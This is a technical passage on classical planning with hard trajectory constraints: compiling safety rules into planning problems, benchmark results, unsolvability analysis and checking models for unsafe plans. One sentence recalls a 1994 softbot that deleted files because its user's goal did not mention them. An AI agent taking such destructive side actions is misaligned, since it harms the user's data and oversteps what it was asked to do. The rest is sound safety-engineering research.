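In Storage, cranes move crates into depots, and without advice LAMA tends to leave a crate where it blocks the entrance. The constraints make the cranes fill the far end first and lift each crate at most once, and LAMA then solves every problem. The PDDL3 column has gaps where PDDL3's operators couldn't express the advice. On the three domains that allow a comparison, LAMA solved 92 of 100 problems with action constraints, 86 with PDDL3 constraints and 75 without advice. The LTLf version did worse than no advice in every domain, so the same advice can help or hurt depending on how a program translates it.

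In the other three domains LAMA already solved every problem, and the advice was meant to improve its plans. In the shopping domain it improved 25 of the 30 plans and shortened the average plan by 40 actions. But the constraints for that domain restrict the planner to one truck, close some of the roads and fix the order of the markets, so a person had already worked out much of the route. The average plan became about seven actions shorter in Rover and three shorter in Openstack. In Trucks and Storage, where the advice was meant to help LAMA find any plan at all, plans became slightly longer, by one action in Trucks and about six in Storage.

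### When the constraints leave no plan

The usual objection to hard constraints is that they may rule out every plan. Even when producing no plan is the right outcome, someone has to find out why the robot isn't moving.

The cause can be hard to see because constraints may conflict only in combination. Marzal and colleagues describe a truck that has to bring one crate to a distributor within 25 time units and another within 35. It can meet either deadline alone. But the first deadline requires the direct road and the second crate is waiting on the other road, so whichever crate the truck delivers first, the other arrives late. Their planner TempLM calculates the earliest and latest time for each fact that every solution needs. In this example, one fact's earliest time is after its latest permitted time, so TempLM can detect that the problem is unsolvable before searching. The user still has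 to work out which deadline to relax.

In 2020, Rebecca Eifler and co-authors proposed an analysis that addresses this question. A plan property is anything that is true or false of a plan, such as reaching a goal or, in a later extension, satisfying a temporal formula. The analysis looks for dependencies between properties across all possible plans, in particular for sets of properties that no plan can satisfy together. It reports the minimal sets, which become achievable if any one property is removed. If a user asks why a plan lacks some property, the answer lists what would become impossible if the planner had to include it.

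The flask example has three properties: delivery to L, the room-C rule and the sealing rule. If the door between X and Y is locked, the only minimal conflict is between delivery and the room-C rule, so relaxing the sealing rule wouldn't help. If the door is open but the robot's battery lasts for only five actions, delivery is compatible with either rule alone, since the detour and the sealed trip through C each take five actions. Satisfying all three properties takes six, so together they form a single minimal conflict, which a battery that lasts for six actions would resolve.

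With n properties there are 2ⁿ combinations, and showing that even one is impossible can require an exhaustive search. Eifler and her co-authors found the complete analysis reasonably feasible on adapted competition problems, and answering a single question much easier.

The analysis doesn't determine which property to drop, and a user in a hurry may well drop the safety rule. The laboratory can prevent this by leaving the room-C rule in the domain file as a hard constraint and analysing only the remaining properties. If the door is locked, the analysis then shows that delivery is impossible, and the user has to either get the door opened or clear the people out of C and have the model changed.

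## Compiling constraints into an ordinary planning problem

The modeller compiled a constraint by hand when they enforced the hygiene rule with the extra fact `exposed`, which records a visit to C until the robot reaches X. The result was an ordinary planning problem that any classical planner could solve. A constraint compiler is a program that does this automatically. It replaces a problem's trajectory constraints with extra facts, preconditions and effects that enforce the same rules.

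In *Incorporation of Temporal Logic Control into Plan Operators* (2000), Rintanen argued for this approach. Building temporal logic into each planning algorithm is a lot of work, and action descriptions can already express much of what the formulas express. If a program compiles the formulas into the actions beforehand, the planner needs no temporal logic. Planners that search backwards from the goal can then use constraints too, although they have no growing sequence of states through which to progress a formula.

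The planner must support conditional effects. A conditional effect, written `c ▷ e`, makes e true only if c is true in the state where the agent takes the action. For example, if moving into C had the effect `held ▷ alarm`, the move would set off an alarm only when the robot was carrying the flask. Many current planners support such effects, including LAMA, which most of the experiments below use.

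Rintanen's compiler accepts rules of the form "either κ is true now, or φ stays true until ε is true". φ and ε are single facts or negated facts, κ is a list of alternatives, and ε need not ever become true. The hygiene rule fits this form: either the robot is not in C, or its gripper stays empty until it is in X. For each rule, the compiler adds one fact that is true while φ is required to stay true. For the hygiene rule, this fact behaves like `exposed`. Each action grows by an amount at most proportional to the total length of the rules, and plan length does not change.

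Rintanen tested compilation on four logistics problems with Bacchus and Kabanza's advice. Without advice, TLPlan solved none of them within an hour. With advice, it took 0.33 to 1.94 seconds using progression and 0.13 to 0.52 seconds when the advice was compiled into the actions. The advice also cut the time that IPP, which searches backwards, took on one problem from 26 minutes to 15 seconds. IPP also solved two problems that it had not solved in 22 hours without advice, although one of them still took over eight hours.

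These results used advice written with `next`. When Rintanen wrote the same advice with `until`, IPP didn't finish any of the four problems in two hours, although it had solved two of them in under half an hour with no advice. He suspects that the "or" conditions in the compiled preconditions caused the slowdown. IPP turns every combination of alternatives into a separate subgoal, so the number of subgoals can grow exponentially. A planner that accepts a compiled problem may therefore still be very bad at solving it.

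### From formulas to automata

Compilers for unrestricted formulas usually translate the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the state trajectory one state at a time and is always in one of finitely many modes. They are usually called "states", but "modes" avoids confusion with the states of the plan. The formula is true of a trajectory if the automaton ends in an accepting mode.

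An automaton for the hygiene rule needs three modes:

| Current mode | State the machine reads | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Robot in C, gripper empty | Exposed |
| Clean | Robot in C, carrying the flask | Violated |
| Clean | Any other | Clean |
| Exposed | Robot in X | Clean |
| Exposed | Robot carrying the flask outside X | Violated |
| Exposed | Any other | Exposed |
| Violated | Any | Violated |

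Clean and exposed are accepting modes. The compiler represents each mode by a fact, gives the actions conditional effects that switch between these facts, and adds a goal condition that the automaton be in an accepting mode. The planner then tracks the automaton's mode as it applies actions during its ordinary search.

The disadvantage is that the automaton can be large. For example, a constraint might require the robot to be in X exactly ten states before the plan ends. Because the plan could end at any state, the automaton has to record whether the robot was in X for each of the last eleven states, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 modes. De Giacomo and Vardi showed that in the worst case the number of modes is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

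Baier and McIlraith's 2006 compiler avoids one of the two exponentials by using nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next modes. It keeps a fact for every mode the automaton could currently be in. For the condition about X, such an automaton needs only 12 modes, because at each visit to X it can either start counting ten more states or wait for a later visit.

But guessing doesn't always help. If a formula requires the robot to visit twenty rooms in any order, either type of automaton needs a separate mode for each possible set of visited rooms, which is over a million modes. Twenty separate automata with two modes each could enforce the same requirement, but a compiler can only split a formula this way when its parts are joined by "and".

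In 2015, Torres and Baier found a translation whose size is only polynomial in the length of the formula. It tracks parts of the formula instead of modes and updates them with bookkeeping actions that the planner has to insert between the ordinary ones. The plans become longer and harder to find.

### Formulas about the past

Some of this growth comes from having to predict, because at each point in the trajectory an LTLf formula constrains states the machine hasn't read yet. A pure-past temporal logic formula is evaluated at the last state, when everything it refers to has already happened. Its basic operators are `yesterday f`, which means that f was true in the previous state, and `f since g`, which means that g was true at some point and f has been true in every state after that.

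The hygiene rule in this logic is that in every state so far, if the robot was holding the flask, then `(not at(X)) since at(C)` was false. The `since` formula is true exactly when the robot has been in C and has not been in X afterwards, which is again what `exposed` means.

A program can track whether such a formula is true with very little memory, because `f since g` is true now if g is true now, or if f is true now and `f since g` was true in the previous state. Plan4Past, a compiler by De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), uses this by storing the previous values of the relevant parts of the formula as facts. The number of extra facts is at most proportional to the formula's length, and the compiler adds no actions. For the condition about X, it needs ten extra facts, one for each of the previous ten steps. Together with `at(X)`, these facts have the same 2,048 combinations that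 the automaton represents as separate states.

Plan4Past doesn't remove the problem for a modeller who already has a formula about the future. The two logics can express the same conditions, but the best known method for translating one into the other is triply exponential in the worst case. The modeller benefits from writing the rule about the past from the start, which is often natural for safety rules. For example, "Never lift the flask unless you have sealed it" already refers to the past. All five of PDDL3's untimed trajectory operators also have short past-time versions.

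### Regression through an action

Bonassi and colleagues took a different approach with TCORE, a compiler that accepts only these five operators: `always`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before`, `sometime` and `sometime-after`. Because PDDL3 forbids nesting them, TCORE doesn't need automata and needs at most one extra fact per constraint. It relies mainly on regression, which works out what must hold before an action for a condition to hold after it. Weld and Etzioni's planner had already used regression in this way.

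Let *l* be a fact or a negated fact, and let Γ*ₗ*(*a*) be the condition under which action *a* makes *l* true. If *a* has several conditional effects that do so, their conditions are joined by "or". If *a* always makes *l* true, Γ*ₗ*(*a*) is TRUE, and if it never does, Γ*ₗ*(*a*) is FALSE. The regression R(φ, *a*) is the formula φ with every fact *f* replaced by

Γ*f*(*a*) or (*f* and not Γ¬*f*(*a*)).

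In words, *f* is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. So φ is true after *a* exactly when R(φ, *a*) is true before *a*.

Take the situation that the room-C rule forbids, `at(C) and held`:

| Action | Regression of `at(C) and held` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Move from S to C | `held` | The move leads to the forbidden situation if the robot is carrying the flask |
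| Pick up the flask in C | `at(C)` | The pick always leads to it, since the robot must be in C to do this |
| Move from C to L | FALSE | The move never leads to it |
| Move from S to X | `at(C) and held` | The action doesn't affect either fact |

Regression here only moves a formula about a single state back through one action. The compiler can compute this regression before the search begins, because it depends on the action's description and not on any particular plan. Progression works forward and on whole temporal formulas.

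### Preconditions for some constraints, goals for others

TCORE handles two kinds of constraint. `always`, `at-most-once` and `sometime-before` are invariant constraints, which a partial plan can violate in a way that later actions cannot undo, so TCORE adds preconditions that block the violating actions. `sometime` and `sometime-after` are landmark constraints, which require the plan to pass through certain states. TCORE adds a fact that records whether each landmark constraint is currently satisfied, and includes that fact in the goal.

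Two kinds of extra fact do the recording. A `seen` fact is true once some formula has been true in any state so far. A `hold` fact is true while a landmark constraint is satisfied. For each action *a*, the additions are as follows:

| Constraint | New precondition | New conditional effects | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `always φ` | R(φ, *a*) | None | None |
| `at-most-once φ` | not (R(φ, *a*) and `seen φ` and not φ) | R(φ, *a*) ▷ `seen φ` | None |
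| `sometime-before φ ψ` | R(φ, *a*) implies `seen ψ` | R(ψ, *a*) ▷ `seen ψ` | None |
| `sometime φ` | None | R(φ, *a*) ▷ `hold` | `hold` |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | None | R(φ, *a*) and not R(ψ, *a*) ▷ not `hold`; R(ψ, *a*) ▷ `hold` | `hold` |

The precondition for `at-most-once` blocks an action that would make φ true again after it has become false. For `sometime-after`, the `hold` fact can change many times. Under `(sometime-after (at C) (at X))`, every move into C makes `hold` false, and the next move into X makes it true again.

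TCORE also sets the extra facts to their correct initial values. If the initial state violates an `always` constraint or makes φ true in a `sometime-before` constraint, TCORE reports that the problem is unsolvable and does not call a planner.

For the flask problem, the room-C rule is an `always` constraint and the sealing rule is `sometime-before`, with φ being `held` and ψ being `sealed`. TCORE leaves out additions that would make no difference because the action doesn't affect the formula. What remains is this:

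| Actions | Addition for the room-C rule | Addition for the sealing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves into C | Precondition `not held` | None |
| Pick in C | Precondition `not at(C)` | Precondition `seen sealed` |
| Four other picks | Precondition `not at(C)` | Precondition `seen sealed` |
| Five seals | None | Effect `seen sealed` |
| Eight other moves, five drops | None | None |

The robot can no longer carry the flask into C, and it can lift the flask only after a sealed flask has been seen. It can never pick up the flask in C, because that action now requires the robot to be both in C and not in C. Adding `not at(C)` has no effect on the other four picks, since they already require the robot to be in another room. A careful modeller would have written almost the same preconditions by hand.

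The compiled problem has 13 facts and still has 25 actions. Only 29 states are reachable, down from 60, and the shortest plan is the sealed detour. The new preconditions check the state an action leads to before the robot takes it, so the last state gets the same check as all the others, which avoids the gap in TLPlan's published algorithm.

### What the translation preserves

Bonassi and colleagues state as a theorem that the original problem has a solution exactly when the compiled problem has one. The theorem does not guarantee that plans for the compiled problem obey the constraints, which safety requires, but they also argue more briefly that every such plan does. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a method closely related to TCORE, namely that a plan is valid for the original problem exactly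 when it is valid for the compiled one.

Compilation can also help the planner where progression couldn't. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make facts false. If the robot seals the flask before the inspector in Y has seen it open, TLPlan keeps extending the plan. TCORE compiles the inspector's constraint, `(sometime (and (flask Y) (not (sealed))))`, by adding to the goal a `hold` fact that can become true only when the flask is open in Y. No action opens a sealed flask, so even the simplified problem has no solution, and the planner can abandon that branch immediately. When the constraint is still achievable, the same estimate guides the search towards Y.

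However, TCORE's preconditions for an invariant constraint only check the next state. If the robot enters a part of the building where every exit leads to a violation, the planner may have to explore that whole part before it backtracks. Steinmetz and colleagues' planner avoids some of this work by learning to recognise such traps.

### The 2021 comparison

Bonassi and colleagues compared TCORE with five other approaches on five domains from the 2006 planning competition. The competition's problems had preferences of the right kind but no untimed hard constraints, so the researchers had to make new problems. They ran several preference-handling planners on each problem for 30 minutes and collected all the plans. From these they took up to five plans that satisfied the most preferences, and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into the hard constraints of a new problem. This produced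 416 problems.

Every approach had 1,800 seconds and 8 GB of memory per problem. LAMA was the planner for the problems that TCORE and the two LTL compilers produced, while OPTIC, MIPS-XXL and SGPlan handle PDDL3 constraints directly. In the table, "automata" is Baier and McIlraith's compiler, whose output can be exponentially large, and "polynomial" is Torres and Baier's.

| Domain (problems) | TCORE | Automata | OPTIC | MIPS-XXL | SGPlan | Polynomial |
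|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (94) | 92 | 35 | 33 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP (98) | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 67 | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| Openstack (90) | 88 | 78 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 10 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 228 | 143 | 50 | 19 |

The polynomial compiler did far worse than the exponential one, so a good worst-case bound is a poor guide to performance on typical constraints. SGPlan, whose fifth version had won every PDDL3 category in 2006, solved only 50 problems, all within about four seconds. Both SGPlan and OPTIC did poorly on problems with landmark constraints. OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on the problems both could solve, because it doesn't compile the problem first, but it ran out of time on many that TCORE solved.

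TCORE's compiled problems also had 21% to 87% fewer facts than the automata compiler's, and 10 to 1,000 times fewer effects.

The exception is TPP, the shopping domain, where TCORE solved 22 problems and the automata compiler solved 58. TCORE needs a grounded problem, in which every action has specific objects in place of its variables. An action that involves four objects can have up to 100 million grounded versions in a problem with 100 objects. Planners can leave out versions that can never apply, but TCORE still didn't get through grounding in several TPP problems. The automata compiler works directly on the actions with variables.

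The way the problems were made limits what the test can show about safety. Each problem has at least one solution because its constraints come from a plan that satisfied them all. The test therefore doesn't measure how quickly a planner can establish that no safe plan exists, as a laboratory would want it to do if somebody locked the door between X and Y. The constraints were also originally preferences about plan quality.

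### Compiling without grounding

Mantenoglou and colleagues addressed the grounding problem with two lifted compilers, which keep the variables. LiftedTCORE follows the same steps as TCORE but uses a version of regression that handles variables. When a constraint contains a specific object and an action has a variable in the same place, LiftedTCORE adds a condition that the two are equal.

In the flask problem, a single description `move(from, to)` stands for all ten moves. Regressing `at(C) and held` through it gives

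((to = C) or (at(C) and not (from = C))) and held.

The negation of this formula becomes a precondition of `move`. The part after "or" can never be true, because the robot always starts its move from the room it is in, but the compiler doesn't detect this. The formula is longer than TCORE's `not held`, but it occurs once, however many rooms the building has.

The second compiler, LCC (Lifted Constraint Compiler), adds the same preconditions and effects to every action, without using regression. These refer to the current state instead of the next one. For the two flask rules, every action gets the preconditions `not (at(C) and held)` and `held implies seen sealed`, and the effect `sealed ▷ seen sealed`. The robot can then carry the flask into C, but it can't do anything afterwards.

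This check happens one step late, so it would accept a plan that broke a rule in its last state, as TLPlan's published algorithm does. LCC prevents this by adding an action, `fin`, which has the same preconditions and must end every plan. The sealed detour becomes a plan with seven actions.

Mantenoglou and colleagues tested both compilers on seven domains from the 2023 planning competition, with 40 problems in each. A generator added constraints to each problem to interfere with its shortest plan. In one puzzle, for example, a pushed robot slides until it hits something, and the target robot can reach the goal in two pushes. Forbidding that robot to enter the square below the goal makes the shortest plan four pushes long. The constraints name specific objects in half of the problems and contain "for all" or "there is" in the other half.

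They also ran the compilers on the 2021 problems, without Openstack. LAMA solved the compiled problems in both tests:

| Compiler | 2023 domains (280) | The five 2023 domains that all four compilers support (200) | 2021 problems (326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 | 173 | 49 |
| TCORE | 245 | 173 | 227 |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 165 | 39 |
| Baier and McIlraith's | 158 | 158 | 161 |

The totals for the 2023 domains understate the performance of Baier and McIlraith's compiler because they include two domains it couldn't process, which contain a type of effect it doesn't support. On the other five, it was not far behind.

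Avoiding grounding made the compiled problems much smaller. TCORE's problems had about 21,000 actions on average and took around five seconds to produce, while those from the lifted compilers had seven or eight actions and took less than a tenth of a second. But the smaller size hardly affected how many problems LAMA solved, because LAMA grounds each problem before it searches. It would help more with planners that never ground, but those planners still have limited support for conditional effects and complex preconditions.

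The late check in LCC sometimes made the planner examine far more states. In the quantum-computing domain with "for all" and "there is" constraints, LAMA examined an average of 408,214 states with LCC and 224 with LiftedTCORE on the problems it solved with all three compilers (LCC, TCORE and LiftedTCORE). Across all domains, LAMA solved 234 problems with both lifted compilers, and planning was faster with LiftedTCORE on 161 of them. LCC still allowed slightly more problems to be solved overall because its formulas are simpler.

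On the 2021 problems, the lifted compilers did very badly, partly because they couldn't run on the 55 Storage problems, but the gap is huge even without those. Some of the 2021 problems have hundreds of constraints, while the 2023 problems have one each on average. A lifted compiler has a single description for each action and must add to it every constraint that might concern some version of that action. LAMA often ran out of memory before it began to search. TCORE can leave most grounded actions unchanged, since few of them affect any given constraint. TCORE is therefore the better choice for a problem with many constraints, and a lifted compiler is better for one with few constraints and many objects.

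### Robots that generate objects while they plan

For some robots, grounding everything beforehand is impossible. To put a block on a tray, a robot arm needs a grip on the block, a position on the tray and a path to follow. In task and motion planning, a symbolic planner chooses the actions and other programs calculate these quantities. The widely used PDDLStream system calls such programs streams. It first makes a plan with placeholders for the missing grips and paths, then runs the streams to fill them in. If they can't, it makes another plan. New objects keep appearing during this process, so no compiler can list them in advance.

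*When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) presents SAM-TD, a compiler for this setting. TCORE can't work there because it grounds the problem first. LiftedTCORE relies on equality tests, which PDDLStream doesn't support, and LCC's extra action disrupts the exchange between planner and streams. SAM-TD combines the two older ideas by turning each LTLf formula into an automaton and using regression to work out, before each action, which mode the automaton will enter. In place of an equality test, it adds a fact for each object that a constraint names, such as `is-white-block`, which is true only of the white block.

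SAM-TD adds a single fact, `valid`, instead of blocking violations with preconditions. The fact is true at the start, and the goal requires it. An action makes `valid` false if it moves any of the automata into a mode from which that automaton can never accept, and no action makes it true again. The robot could still take such an action in the model, but it could not then reach the goal. The planner's simplified estimate shows this immediately, for the same reason as with the sealed flask, so the planner drops the branch before any stream calculates a path for it.

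To test whether enforcing constraints through the goal was worthwhile, Zaman and Neary built a second version that uses preconditions. In two of their three test environments it ran out of time with only a few constraints, and in the third it ran out of memory at 15 constraints, before planning had started. The cause is related to the problem Rintanen had with IPP. Each constraint can add a precondition with several alternatives, and Fast Downward, the underlying planner, makes a separate copy of the action for every combination. With three alternatives per constraint, 15 constraints produce over 14 million copies. If the same conditions are written as conditional effects, the alternatives add rather than multiply. TCORE also uses preconditions and does well, probably because regression through a grounded action usually leaves a very short formula or none.

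In one of the test environments, a robot must move coloured blocks across a table without taking them through a danger region, and must place the white block before moving the red one. The constraints can refer only to the symbolic part of the model, not to the paths themselves, so the danger rule uses a fact, `InDanger`, that records whether a block takes a route marked as dangerous. If the model marks a route as safe but the arm's path along it cuts through the region, the plan still satisfies the rule.

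Zaman and Neary also compared SAM-TD with six other compilers on ordinary planning problems. They tested six problems from the 2006 competition, each with five increasing numbers of constraints, for 30 tests in all. The limits were 180 seconds and 3 GiB of memory. The times are geometric means over the 11 tests that every compiler passed.

| Compiler | Tests solved (of 30) | Time on shared tests |
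|---|---|---|
| SAM-TD | 30 | 1.88 s |
| TCORE | 30 | 2.16 s |
| Plan4Past | 30 | 2.47 s |
| Baier and McIlraith's | 30 | 2.71 s |
| LCC | 22 | 1.15 s |
| LiftedTCORE | 22 | 6.77 s |
| Torres and Baier's | 15 | 9.55 s |

Supporting streams clearly doesn't hurt SAM-TD on ordinary problems. The test can't rank the top four, however, because all of them solved every problem and their times differ by less than a second, with only one run per test. It also leaves out TPP, the domain where TCORE had trouble with grounding. LCC and LiftedTCORE ran out of memory in Storage once there was more than one level of constraints, which fits their results on the 2021 problems.

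Zaman and Neary replayed every plan on the original problem and checked it against the original formulas, without using the facts the compiler had added, so they didn't have to rely on the compiler being correct. This check takes little computation compared with planning, and it would catch a programming error, which no theorem about the method can exclude.

On the robot problems, compilation took only 30 to 80 milliseconds per constraint. The time spent on search and on calculating grips and paths stayed about the same as constraints were added. Most of the time went into grounding, which replaces the variables in actions with objects. SAM-TD keeps these variables, but Fast Downward grounds the problem before each search, and PDDLStream starts a new search whenever the streams fail to complete a plan. Each added constraint makes the problem larger, so every round of grounding takes longer.

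## Searching for unsafe plans to test a planning model

A modeller who enforces the room-C rule with handwritten preconditions instead of a compiler needs to know whether those preconditions cover every action. Running the planner is a poor test. If it returns the detour, at least one safe plan exists, but the model may also allow an unsafe plan of the same length, which the planner could return next time.

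Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, proposed searching directly for unsafe plans. The modeller negates the safety property, adds the negation to the problem as a hard constraint, and runs a planner with the usual initial state and goal. Any plan it finds is a counterexample, because it reaches the goal and violates the property. If there is no such plan, every plan for this goal satisfies the property.

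The negation of `always φ` is `sometime not φ`, so negating a safety constraint requires the planner to reach a state it would normally have to avoid. The planner's distance estimates can then guide the search towards the violation.

### The test on the flask problem

For the room-C rule, the test adds this constraint to the original problem:

```
(:constraints (sometime (and (at C) (held))))
```

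The shortest solution is "pick, move to C, move to L, drop", so the original model allows the violation. If the modeller adds the room-C rule as a second constraint, the problem becomes unsolvable. This would happen with any model because the two constraints contradict each other, so the result only confirms that the compiler and the planner handle them correctly.

The test is more informative when the modeller has enforced the rule by hand. Suppose the two moves into C require an empty gripper and the robot can't pick up the flask in C. The robot isn't carrying the flask in C in any of this model's 48 reachable states, so the test finds no plan. If somebody then adds a goods lift from X to C and forgets the empty-gripper precondition, the test returns "pick, move to X, take the lift to C, move to L, drop". The detour also has five actions, so an ordinary run of the planner could have returned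 either plan.

A test that finds no counterexample can also be misleading. If the door between X and Y is locked and there is no lift, the model with the handwritten preconditions has no plans, and therefore no unsafe ones. Shrinah and Eder avoid this by first checking that the goal is achievable.

### Why the goal stays in the test

Model checkers, which search a system's reachable states for a violation of a formula, are the usual tools for this kind of question. Several research groups had applied them to planning models without specifying a goal. Shrinah and Eder object that, without a goal, a model checker may report a sequence of actions that no planner would return.

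One example comes from earlier work by Smith and co-authors, who wanted to know whether a planner might waste resources on a science mission. They checked whether every plan schedules five activities that produce data. The buffer held four blocks of data, and only two activities could empty it. The model checker reported a sequence that ran those two activities first, while the buffer was still empty, and then had room for only four of the five. But the planner's goal was to schedule all five, so it would have rejected this sequence. A modeller who tries to eliminate such false alarms may add restrictions that block useful plans.

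Shrinah and Eder used a cave-diving problem from the 2014 planning competition as their case study. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for every swim and every photograph. The goal is to photograph the first location inside the cave and return to the surface, which the diver can reach only from the entrance. The safety property is that the diver must never be inside the cave, away from the entrance, without a full tank on hand. They used the model checker Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL, which translates the constraint into an automaton.

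| What the sequence had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Break the rule | Prepare a tank, enter the water, swim to the first location |
| Break the rule and take the photograph | Prepare two tanks, enter the water, swim to the first location, take the photograph |
| Break the rule and achieve the full goal at some point (Spin only) | Prepare four tanks, take the photograph, return to the surface, enter the water again, swim to the first location |
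| Break the rule, then achieve the full goal | Neither tool found such a sequence in an exhaustive search |

In the third test, the diver drowns after achieving the goal, by which point a planner would have stopped. Shrinah and Eder therefore changed the Spin model for the fourth test so that no action is possible once the goal holds.

The final result is unsurprising, since a diver who has run out of oxygen inside the cave can't swim back. The study shows that the method works on a small problem with one diver, but it didn't find a new error in the model. The Spin results also depend on a model translation that Shrinah and Eder had not verified.

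Tests on artificial models in which actions raise or lower counters measured how much searching the method required. When a violation was closer than the goal, the method examined more states than a search without a goal, because it had to continue until it reached the goal. In models without violations, Spin examined fewer states with the goal than without it, because it could stop at the goal. MIPS-XXL examined more once the goal was over three steps away, because the automaton made the problem larger.

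### Which planners and goals the result covers

The argument for keeping the goal assumes a sound planner, one that returns only plans that achieve the goal. Shrinah and Eder also assume that the planner returns no redundant plans. A plan is redundant if it would still achieve the goal with some of its actions removed. By their definition, only a non-redundant plan counts as a valid counterexample.

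Their method doesn't fully enforce this definition. Suppose the goal in the original flask problem is to put the flask in X. The shortest plan that breaks the room-C rule is "pick, move to C, move to S, move to X, drop". This plan is redundant because the robot can skip the trip to C and back. But it reaches the goal only with its last action, so it passes both versions of the test. They prove that a counterexample reaches the goal and breaks the rule, but not that every action in it is necessary.

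There is also a counterexample with no redundant actions, in which the robot carries the flask through C, L and Y to X. A planner that guarantees shortest plans would never return this six-action plan, since going straight to X takes three actions. The modeller should still take it seriously, because many planners don't guarantee shortest plans, and the route through C may become the fastest if a faulty door makes the move from S to X very slow.

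When an exhaustive search finds no counterexample, the assumption about redundancy matters less. The planner version's result then covers every plan that achieves the goal, redundant or not, while the model-checker version's result covers only plans that stop as soon as the goal is true. For example, if the flask is already in L at the start, the model-checker version allows no actions and so reports no counterexample, but the planner version finds a plan in which the robot carries the flask from L into C and back.

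Changing the goal can change the verdict. The second row of the table shows the plan for a user who asks for the photograph but forgets to ask for the diver's return. Shrinah and Eder call such a goal illegal because the competition's goals always include the return, but the model doesn't prevent a user from setting it. The 1994 softbot likewise deleted files because its user's goal didn't mention them.

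They accept that each result holds for a single goal and suggest repeating the test for every goal the planner may receive. This is practical for a laboratory that only moves flasks between five rooms. If users can set any goal, a search without a goal is the safer test, even though it will raise some false alarms. Each result also depends on the initial state, so a robot that replans after a failure needs a new test from its current state.

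### Validating, searching and proving

The easiest check is to validate a single plan, though the result applies only to that plan. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) presents VAL, a program that executes a plan on the model, checks that each action is applicable, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. A version released in May 2006 also handles trajectory constraints, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

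A validator is much simpler than a planner, so it is less likely to contain mistakes, though it may still have some. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator for plans whose actions have durations, with a machine-checked proof that it follows the formal definition of a valid plan.

Searching for an unsafe plan takes more work, but any planner can do it, and VAL can confirm the result. One counterexample shows that the model allows a violation. If the planner runs out of time or memory, or stops after discarding states that might have led to a solution, the modeller still does not know whether an unsafe plan exists.

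Proving that no unsafe plan exists requires a planner that can prove a problem unsolvable. Planning research had mostly focused on finding plans, so the 2016 *Unsolvability International Planning Competition* awarded points only for correctly identifying unsolvable problems. *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020) is the code of a planner built for this purpose. Three variants of the planner entered the competition, and each proved more problems unsolvable than any of the other competitors.

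A planner that reports "unsolvable" may also have a bug, and its answer includes no plan to validate. Researchers have therefore developed certificates of unsolvability that a separate program can check. In the flask model with handwritten preconditions, the formula `not (at(C) and held)` can serve as such a certificate. It is true in the initial state, and no action can make it false. A checker only has to go through the 25 actions to confirm that the robot never carries the flask in C.

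*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) points out that, unless NP equals PSPACE, certificates of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case, whereas a plan is usually short.

### Errors that every check misses

VAL, the planner and the certificate checker all use the same action descriptions, so they can all miss the same error. Suppose the seal on the flask takes an hour to harden, but in the model `seal` makes `sealed` true immediately. The sealed detour passes validation, the search finds no plan that carries an open flask, and a proof confirms that none exists in the model, but the real robot still carries a leaking flask through the building.

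A missing fact has the same effect. None of the twelve facts in the flask model mentions people. The modeller knew that people work in C and wrote a rule about that room. If those people hold a meeting in Y, the detour takes the flask past them, and all three checks still pass.

Such errors may become more common as language models write more of the action descriptions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most planning descriptions written by language models have correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% on the Planetarium benchmark had the right meaning.

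### Repairing a model from test plans

One way to find errors in a model is to compare it with plans whose outcome is already known. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023) take a plan known to work and compute the smallest set of changes that makes the model accept it. Their program found the best repair within a second for all but one of the flawed test domains.

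Relying only on plans that work can make a model less safe. Suppose the laboratory's records include a delivery through C from before the room-C rule. The current model rejects that plan, so the program might "repair" the model by removing the precondition that the gripper must be empty. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), a language model writes the domain and receives error messages from VAL, which tests working plans on it. These tests can detect a precondition that is too strict but not one that is missing, because working plans still run without errors when a precondition is missing.

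*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses plans that the flawed model accepts but that are infeasible in reality. The modeller can supply the unsafe lift plan as a negative example, and the program must then change the model to reject it.

Several small repairs may satisfy the same tests, and a program that only counts changes can't identify the one the modeller intended. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested whether language models could use the names of actions and facts to identify the intended repair. They compared proposed repairs with the correct ones on 12 competition domains containing randomly introduced errors. Their score, F₁, is 1 only if a method proposes every correct change and no others. The symbolic method scored 0.49, and the best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87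 without seeing the test plans.

However, GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, and only 6% in one domain. With access to the test plans, the best result was DeepSeek V4 Pro's 92%. The symbolic method passes every test by design. A language model's repair may be closer to what the modeller meant, but somebody still has to run the tests before using it.

A finite list of bad plans can't cover every way of breaking a rule. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher (2026) let the modeller require that all plans for a given initial state and goal follow a temporal formula over actions. Shrinah and Eder test whether a model meets this condition, while Sheng and Bercher's task is to change the model until it does. Deciding whether a limited number of changes is enough is PSPACE-complete.

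One of their examples is the rule that a robot hand may not pick up a second block before it has dropped the first. As printed, though, the formula requires a drop after every pick. They leave the goal empty, so every applicable sequence of actions counts as a plan, including sequences that end with a pick and so violate the formula. Only a model in which the hand never picks anything up can satisfy it. This is the same mistake as in `(not held) until sealed`.

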